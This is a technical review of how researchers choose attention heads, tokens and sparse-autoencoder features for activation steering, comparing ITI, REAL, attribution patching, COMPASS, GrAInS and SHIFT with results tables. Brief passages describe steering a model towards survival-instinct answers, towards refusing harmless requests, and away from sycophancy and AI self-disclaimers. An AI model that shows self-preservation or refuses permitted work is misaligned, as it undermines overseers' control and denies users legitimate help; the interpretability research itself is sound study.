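where θ is a direction of length 1 that points towards truthful answers and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Multiplying by σ puts all heads on a common scale, so a single α can serve for all of them. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads, fewer than 5% of the total.

Taking the direction θ from the probe's weights amounts to one gradient step on the probe, but using the difference of means worked better. The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. This score was 30.5% without an edit, 34.8% with the probe directions and 42.3% with the difference of means. The final version of ITI therefore uses the probes only to choose the heads.

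Editing all the heads, with α retuned, gave 35.4%, so selection helped with written answers. It made little difference on multiple-choice questions (28.3% for all heads and 28.8% for 48). The comparison supports editing fewer heads, but it doesn't show that probe accuracy is the right way to pick them.

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep ITI's difference-of-means vectors but replace its linear probes. They argue that a head's activations often mix several functions, which a linear probe cannot separate. For each head, they train a small network that compresses the activation into a string of eight codes from a list of 32, then rebuilds the activation from them. An extra term in the loss pushes true and false answers towards different codes. Two further small networks learn which strings are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The detector's score for an answer is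 the difference between the log-probabilities that these two networks give its string.

REAL ranks each head by how often its detector scores a random true answer above a random false one. It also uses this figure to set the strength of the edit, so the heads with the best detectors are edited most strongly. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the true answer the highest probability, with 48 heads edited.

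| Model | No edit | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improves on ITI by a relative 20% on average and by as much as 81.5%. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where ITI badly hurt performance and REAL scored 4.2 points above the unedited model. ITI scored below the unedited model on four of the seven models tested. Zhan and colleagues suspect that grouped-query attention causes this on the newer ones. In that design, several heads share the same keys and values, the vectors that an attention head matches against and copies from.

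The number of heads also affects accuracy. On Llama 2 7B Chat, REAL did best with 30 heads (40.7%). Accuracy fell to 17.8% when all 1,024 heads were edited at equal strength, which makes the two methods identical. The total strength of the edit probably explains some of that drop, since Li and colleagues still improved on the unedited model when they edited every head with a smaller α.

Choosing better heads helps much less when the vectors are also learned. With LoFiT, which learns its vectors from preferred and rejected answers, using the heads REAL chose raised accuracy on the same model only from 59.6% to 60.9%. REAL is also slow to set up, since training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another, though they can be trained in parallel.

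Zhan and colleagues also combined the heads' scores into a ranking of layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering the five highest-ranked layers raised the average probability of answers that show a survival instinct from 0.534 to 0.618. The same edit at the five lowest-ranked layers lowered it to 0.490. The ranking made less difference for three other behaviours, and each test had only about 50 questions.

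### Estimating a component's effect from one gradient

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's activation a with its activation a′ from a contrasting prompt, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is the resulting change in a chosen score L, such as the difference between two logits. This takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a single 1,024-token prompt.

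The first-order rule provides a shortcut. For the score L and the change a′ − a, it gives

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇L(a)

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this estimate under that name. It takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are.

The estimate fails when L is nonlinear between a and a′. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. Its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first position's score minus the second's.

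| Patch | Slope at the start | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s from 6 to 0 | 0.0025 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| s from 0 to 6 | 0.25 | +1.5 | +0.498 |

At s = 6, the head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, so the curve is flat and the estimate is more than 30 times too small. In the opposite direction, the estimate is three times too large and also impossible, because a weight cannot exceed 1. Kramár and colleagues found that flat regions like this caused attribution patching to miss many important components. To address this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

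Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises L by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the second effect by 10%, as −9.9, shrinks the estimate to 0.1. They therefore repeat the backward pass, blocking one layer's contribution each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates, because the two effects are unlikely to cancel in every repeat.

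The errors are often large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between components, and the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the five most influential components in 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20% for identifying which person a sentence refers to and 53% for recalling facts.

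Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. They correct for this by adding the second-order term, which measures how fast the gradient changes along a′ − a. Computing it takes one more backward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction cut the error on the first task from 20% to 8%, but on factual recall only from 53% to 51%.

Choosing where to edit depends mainly on how the components rank, and attribution patching is better at ranking them than at estimating the size of their effects. In GPT-2, its top 20 heads for the task about people included 19 of the true top 20. The missing head, which has a known role in the task, ranked 27th instead of seventh because its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small. Measuring the leading candidates exactly catches such errors only if the list is long enough to include the misranked heads.

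Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors in attribution patching's estimates on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and add the median error to all the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2 9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

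With integrated gradients, the estimate uses the average slope instead:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·(average of ∇L along the line from a to a′)

In the attention example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points between 6 and 0 is 0.083. Multiplying this by the change of −6 gives −0.498, which matches the true change. For a smooth score, the estimate approaches the exact value as the number of points grows. Using ten points reduced the error on the GPT-2 task from 18% to 3%. But each head needs its own path and its own set of backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

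### COMPASS scores heads by their push on the first token

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, October 2026) estimates a head's effect in a way that takes less compute. Its six-step method is meant to help a model solve more mathematics problems when the prompt asks for the answer without an explanation.

1. Run the model once on each training problem and mark its answer right or wrong. Save the output of every head at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. For two of the three datasets, keep 800 problems of each kind.
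2. For each head, take the mean output on problems that the model got right minus the mean on those it got wrong, and scale this difference to length 1. This is the head's correctness direction, θ. As in ITI, σ is the standard deviation along it.
3. Multiply σθ by W_O, the head's output matrix, which converts the head's output into a vector in the residual stream. The result, δ = W_O·σθ, is what the edit adds to the stream for each unit of strength α.
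4. Record how often each vocabulary token comes first in right answers and in wrong ones. The difference between these frequencies is a vector called Δp, with one entry per token. Right answers more often began with "To" and wrong ones with "$".
5. Convert Δp into a direction in the residual stream with the model's unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final activation into logits. The direction is u = W_UᵀΔp, and the head's score is s = u·δ.
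6. Edit the eight heads with the highest scores within a band of late layers, by adding ασθ to their outputs.

Suppose "To" begins 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while "$" begins 20% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Then Δp is 0.3 for "To" and −0.3 for "$". If a head's δ raises the logit of "To" by 0.2 and lowers that of "$" by 0.1, the head scores 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09. The score doesn't depend on how well the head separates right answers from wrong ones, so even a head that separates them widely scores zero if its δ has no effect on these logits.

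The score measures only a head's direct effect on the output. Apart from a final rescaling step, u is the gradient of Δp·(logits) at the end of the residual stream. COMPASS applies it as if δ reached that point unchanged, whereas attribution patching backpropagates the gradient through every later layer. An early head that works by changing where later heads attend can therefore score near zero, even if its effect on the output is strong.

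This explains why the method needs a band of late layers. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be compared fairly across depths. They add up the positive scores in each layer, use the totals to find where the late rise begins, and test several bands and strengths on 300 separate problems. In the comparison of bands they show, the last layer alone worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last two layers worked best for Qwen3 4B. The totals were close to zero in the first two thirds of both networks. They take this as a sign that heads there contribute little to the output, but the scores can't establish that because they leave out indirect effects.

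The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Qwen3 4B: GSM8K | Gemma 4 12B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B: MATH-500 | Gemma 4 12B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.8 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 | 55.2 | 68.4 |
| ITI | 73.8 | 71.9 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| COMPASS | 83.7 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 45.2 | 77.8 | 79.8 |

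Dutta and colleagues give the average gain on GSM8K as 16 percentage points, but the individual gains they report are 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6, which average 23. The edit also helped on datasets not used to fit it. With the settings from GSM8K, accuracy on altered versions of those problems rose from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% for Qwen.

These gains are relative to a prompt that discourages the model from showing its working. The edited models wrote short derivations, and Llama's average answer on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens. Unedited Llama scored 83.4% when prompted to reason step by step, almost the same as with COMPASS. The edit seems mainly to restore working that the first prompt had suppressed, although it used 20% to 70% fewer tokens than step-by-step prompting. It would be useful to know how much of the gain the unedited model would get if it were made to start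 its answer with "To".

In Dutta and colleagues' ablation run on MATH-500, COMPASS raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Moving eight random heads from the same band along their own correctness directions gave 41.1%, and moving the selected heads in random directions gave 39.7%. The choice of heads and the choice of directions both appear to matter, but the whole gain is 21 problems out of 500.

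On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose as more heads were edited, from 65.0% with none to 75.1% with one, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight. Reversing the direction lowered it to 46.8%. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 53.8% without an edit, 77.6% with the edit and 28.0% with the direction reversed.

Dutta and colleagues report that ITI lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen. (The unedited scores in their main results are slightly higher, as the table shows.) Across three datasets and three models, ITI hurt performance in eight of nine cases. This agrees with Zhan and colleagues' results on newer models and is good evidence that probe accuracy alone is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

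The comparison with ITI is weaker evidence for the COMPASS score in particular. Dutta and colleagues ran ITI with eight heads and strengths from 8 to 32. A weak enough edit would have left accuracy almost unchanged, so the large drops in accuracy suggest that even the lowest strength was too high. ITI could also pick heads at any depth, while COMPASS was limited to late layers that had already done well in a trial. A fairer test would pick the heads with the best probes from those same late layers.

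Editing every layer was also competitive on one model. Fractional Reasoning does this along a direction computed from prompts with and without step-by-step instructions. On Qwen3 4B, it tied with COMPASS on MATH-500 at 77.8% and came within two points on the other datasets, though its answers were longer. On Llama and Gemma, it was further behind on GSM8K.

### Choosing heads by their effect on a whole reply

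The first token says little about whether a reply will be flattering or written in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, measure a head's effect on the probability of complete replies. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save the model's reply to each. They then run the prose prompt, patch in one head's activation from the verse prompt, and compute

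L = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token contributes and nobody has to judge the text at this stage. A head ranks highly if patching it makes the verse reply more likely relative to the prose one. The researchers measured this effect directly with activation patching and estimated it with attribution patching.

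They tested the rankings on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it more critical of work that the user claims to love, and turning prose into verse. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts. A reply counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for concept, relevance and fluency. The table gives the success rate for edits that add a difference of means, averaged over the three models and 120 combinations of strength and number of heads.

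| How the heads were chosen | Refusal | Less sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Probe accuracy, as in ITI | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| At random | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Attribution patching did as well as the exact measurement, so its errors seem to have mattered little for selection. Across all the types of edit that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried, both kinds of patching averaged 0.40, probes 0.34 and random heads 0.27. Patching's advantage over probes was largest for verse, where probe-selected heads were hardly better than random ones. Ranking heads by the effect of setting their output to zero averaged only 0.26, so a head that the model needs for a behaviour may not be a good place to induce it.

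The best way to choose heads also depends on the edit. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average on verse prompts instead of adding a difference, probe-selected heads scored 0.30 on verse, compared with 0.15 for heads selected by attribution patching. With trained edits, their method did significantly better than probes or random heads in only 44% of comparisons, compared with 94% for difference-of-means edits. This is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' result with LoFiT, where head selection added little once the vectors were trained.

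These averages include many settings that were too weak to work or strong enough to ruin the text, and choosing heads well mattered less at the best settings. On the Qwen model, the best 9% of heads by attribution patching produced refusals in 94% of cases at the right strength. A random 10% of heads reached the same rate, as did all the heads at the lowest strength. Good selection let the edit work with fewer heads and at a wider range of strengths, but did not raise its best result. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering every head may be enough for simple concepts. These refusal rates don't measure whether a smaller edit does less harm elsewhere in the model.

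Success rates were less consistent on new prompts from other datasets, ranging from 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and 10% to 30% for reducing sycophancy.

### Choosing tokens with integrated gradients

Gradients can also identify the tokens in a prompt that lead to an unwanted answer. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, start from examples with a preferred and a rejected answer, and define

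f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(rejected answer | x)

where x is the prompt as a list of token vectors. They apply integrated gradients to all these vectors at once, starting from a neutral baseline such as zeros. Five points along the path are enough for text, and because one backward pass covers every token, the method avoids the high cost of following each head's path separately. Adding up the entries for a token gives it a signed score. Positive tokens favour the preferred answer and negative tokens the rejected one.

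For text, Nguyen and colleagues take the three most positive and three most negative tokens. They replace the positive ones with the baseline and record how the activation at the last token changes in each layer, then do the same with the negative ones. They extract the main direction of each set of changes over 50 examples, v⁺ for the positive tokens and v⁻ for the negative ones. The steering vector for a layer is v⁺ − v⁻. During generation, the method adds a multiple of this vector at every layer and every token, then rescales the activation to its original length.

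The selected tokens therefore only help to build the vector, and the edit itself applies across tokens and layers. Applying it only at the last token of the prompt lowered the TruthfulQA score on Qwen2.5 7B from 59.9% to 53.9%. Restricting it to the best single layer made little difference (59.0%), but finding that layer requires a search. The table compares the full edit with CAA, in per cent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B: TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
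|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.2 | 51.4 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
| CAA | 44.6 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| GrAInS | 47.4 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 74.3 |

GrAInS was slightly better than CAA at raising truthfulness and much better at preserving general knowledge. Part of the advantage in preserving knowledge comes from the rescaling step, which is separate from the gradient-based choice of tokens. Without rescaling, Qwen's MMLU score fell to 70.7%.

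The choice of tokens did affect truthfulness. On Llama, random tokens gave 38.5%, tokens chosen by the ordinary gradient 41.7%, and tokens chosen by integrated gradients 47.4%. Random tokens therefore achieved about a third of the best method's gain over the unedited model, and most of the rest came from using integrated gradients instead of the slope at a single point. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the same flat-curve problem, in which the ordinary gradient can be tiny even for a token that decides the answer because the model is already confident. Accuracy was highest with three tokens on Llama and five on Qwen, and using more did not help.

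The same procedure works for models that also take images, whose tokens include image patches. It reduced the rate of hallucinated answers from 62.4% to 51.4% on LLaVA 1.6 7B and from 52.3% to 47.3% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, though light fine-tuning reached 46.1% on Qwen. In a separate safety test, the most influential tokens were mostly text in 31% of examples, mostly image patches in 26%, and a mixture in the rest. Choosing from both kinds of token gave better results than choosing from only one.

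## How do sparse autoencoders and gradients pick out features to edit?

Editing a whole attention head can change more than intended, because one head often serves several functions. Editing single neurons has the same problem, since many of them respond to unrelated concepts. The likely reason, according to Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have independent directions, so the concepts have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. A researcher can then add or remove one feature at a time, but the hard part is choosing the right ones from so many.

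### A dictionary of detectors

Each feature i has a reading direction wᵢ and a writing direction vᵢ. The feature's value for an activation h is

fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

This is a linear detector that outputs zero instead of a negative score. The autoencoder then writes the activation as

h = f₁(h)·v₁ + f₂(h)·v₂ + … + c + ε(h)

where c is a constant vector and ε(h) is the error, the part of h that the features miss. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the vectors on a large store of activations to keep two quantities small: the squared length of ε(h) and the sum of the feature values. The second makes the dictionary sparse, because the cheapest solution leaves most features at zero on any given input. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, counted about 103 active features per input on average.

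Sparsity matters because three concepts can fit into two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together. Suppose h has two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions of length 1 spaced 120° apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let each wᵢ equal vᵢ and leave out the constants. The activation 2v₁ = (2, 0) gives feature 1 a value of 2 and the others zero, so the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly. But 2v₁ + 2v₂ = (1, 1.73) gives features 1 and 2 a value of 1 each, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

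An editor can remove a feature by subtracting fᵢ(h)·vᵢ from the activation, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of vᵢ. Most methods leave the error term in place so that the autoencoder's mistakes don't disturb the model. Editing features doesn't change this error, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the autoencoders trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

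### Where the labels come from

Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so researchers name the features after training. They usually run the model on a lot of text, gather the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The label therefore describes what activates the feature, which depends on wᵢ. An edit adds or subtracts vᵢ, and the label is not direct evidence of what that does.

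A label can also overstate what a feature detects in the input. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features of the kind earlier work had linked to reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and other text. For each feature, they then took a few tokens that it responded to strongly and inserted them into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They examined remaining features using counterexamples written by a language model, and none of those tested met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

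Those criteria are strict, since a feature has to stay active under any paraphrase that keeps the logic. But Ma and colleagues also give a plausible reason for the failures. Representing the many forms of reasoning would take many features, while a recurring word such as "wait" needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the word. Strengthening such a feature may make the model write "wait" more often without improving its reasoning.

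### Ranking features by their effect on the output

A gradient gives evidence about the output side. The first-order rule works for features as it does for attention heads: if m is the score of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, removing feature i changes it by about −fᵢ·(vᵢ·∇m). Here is how three invented features would compare:

| Feature | Value f | Slope v·∇m | Estimated change in m on removal |
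|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Ranking by activation would put A first, although removing B has ten times the effect. Removing feature C does nothing because it is inactive, but adding it would raise m the most because it has the steepest slope. The right score is therefore f times the slope for removing a feature, and the slope alone for adding a fixed amount of it.

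Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well gradient estimates and linear probes predict the direction in which the output changes when a single feature is removed. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the gradient was right in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal changed the output, and the probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance, apparently in part because they use only the last token and so predict no change for features active only at earlier ones.

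In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical test ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but they also found on new prompts that sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

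More data from ordinary prompts provably can't fully fix the problem, because it shows how the output varies only along directions in which the activations vary. If an edit pushes the activation in some other direction, two models could behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. The gradient avoids this because it comes from the model's own computation.

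Evidence from activations can still help narrow the search for features to edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores gave weaker steering than was possible. But features whose directions were close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, including some without top scores.

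Shu and colleagues tested the removal score, which they call GradSAE, on questions about short passages. They used only questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly. For each question, they computed f times the slope for every feature, averaged it over the tokens and kept the positive scores. They then set the top features to zero at every token. The table shows the percentage of answers that remained exactly right.

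| Features set to zero | Chosen by activation alone | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| about 51 (half of those active) | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Setting the lowest-scoring features to zero left at least 98% of answers correct, whether features were ranked by activation or by GradSAE. Only 18% of the features in the top half by activation were also in GradSAE's top half. The gap between the two rankings was wider in later layers. At layer 31, removing the top half left 69.5% of answers correct with the activation ranking and 6.5% with GradSAE. The same pattern held for an autoencoder on Llama 3 8B.

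GradSAE's gradient ranking also depended more on the question than the activation ranking did. When different questions were asked about the same passage, the top half of features overlapped by 90% when ranked by activation and by 50% when ranked by GradSAE. Activation mostly reflects the passage, which all the questions share.

This test somewhat favors GradSAE, because GradSAE estimates how much each feature supports the answer and the test measures whether the model still gives that answer. Steering the model towards a different answer was much harder. Shu and colleagues removed the top features for one question and inserted the top features from another question about the same passage. With ten features chosen by GradSAE, the model gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when features were ranked by activation. Using more features gave worse results.

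### Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT

Ranking features by influence doesn't determine which ones to remove, and Marks and colleagues leave that decision to a person. They trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature and error term affects a chosen output. Because the simple gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers, they used integrated gradients with ten points. The features that pass a threshold and the strongest connections between them form a sparse feature circuit.

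Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the features, because each error term in the circuit is a whole vector that no one has interpreted. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model.

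SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses such a circuit to repair a classifier that relies on the wrong signal:

1. Compute the circuit for the classifier's accuracy on its training data, estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero.
2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person sees the passages that activate the feature most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed.
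3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

Step 2 draws on both activating inputs and output effects, so it depends less on the usual kind of label.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The training labels therefore didn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. The classifier's circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women.

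They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
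| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Removing 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competitor, trains a classifier whose only inputs are an activation's similarities to a list of concept vectors. SHIFT, in which a person reads and judges the features, did better on all three measures. It also equalled or beat the automatic choice of 55 features, which relied on an attribution score and gender labels from the balanced set. Although the further training used the original one-sided biographies, it brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data.

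Neurons were a poor substitute for sparse autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to edit, the classifier kept most of its reliance on gender.

The SHIFT result is strong evidence for one small model and one obvious confound. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal beforehand, but the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset and knew the signal was gender. The evidence would be more convincing if people who had not seen the setup used SHIFT to find a subtler signal. Reading 67 features by hand is manageable, but a circuit in a large model could contain far more.

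*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, automates the judgement. It selects features by their attribution to a probe, which avoids the cost of a human or a language model as judge, and scores the result as

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (best achievable accuracy − accuracy before)

For the profession figures above, this formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT and 0.44 for the neuron method. The automatic version is practical for comparing many autoencoders, but it needs a probe for the unwanted signal, so unlike SHIFT it can't find a signal that no one has labelled.

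### Features that detect and features that act

SHIFT removes features that are already active. Making a model write about a concept requires adding a feature where it may be absent, so the effect of the writing direction matters most. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which raise the probability of a recognisable group of tokens.

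Both of their scores start from the same list. They multiply a feature's writing direction by the unembedding matrix, after the model's usual rescaling, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add a large amount of the feature, ten times the highest feature value. They then take the best-ranked token from the list and compute

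(1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much the edit raises this quantity. Computing it requires one run per feature and no gradient. It also measures the effect of a large edit directly, where a first-order estimate might be inaccurate.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and features in between scored low on both. A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model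 write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B from the weights alone. In early layers, many reading directions matched coherent groups of input tokens, and in late layers, many writing directions matched groups of output tokens. They also found that removing a feature whose writing direction pointed to a coherent group changed the logit of the top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other features of matched size, the median was at most 0.13.

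Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores. Keeping only features that scored above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of concept-related tokens in the steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per text, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. This test is partly circular because it counts tokens from the same list that the output score uses. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

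| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times over AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, however, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the reported gain appeared before any filtering. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain this.

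The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. A user who wants one particular concept can't discard it because its feature steers badly, but they can use the output score to find out, with little compute, that they need another feature or method. Even with the filter, steering worked only about half as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

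### When one feature has several effects

A feature with a high output score on one prompt at one strength may not score highly on other prompts or at other strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the logits. Across three types of autoencoder, few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features for operations such as copying an earlier word had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word that loses probability depends on what the model was about to copy. Averaging attribution scores over a few prompts could therefore be misleading, because such a feature can be important on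 every prompt without providing a fixed direction for steering.

Changing the strength can also change what kind of effect steering has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which tests only one of many possible conditions. They varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with random directions.

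A feature's label can describe the contexts where the feature is normally active without predicting how editing it changes the text. One feature of Qwen3 1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The unedited model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature by 500, roughly a third of the activation's usual length, lowered this to 34.4%, and the model began to write in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Strengthening it by 1,000 lowered the rate to zero. Suppressing the feature also reduced disclaimers, to 3.1% at a strength of −1,000.

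Much of the philosophical text was poor. Only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit, although the usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of them. A disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Most answers still had one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's word "switch" seems a little strong. They tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clear case, but Qwen's text had often broken down by the time the style changed, which would have hidden other cases. They don't estimate how common such features are.

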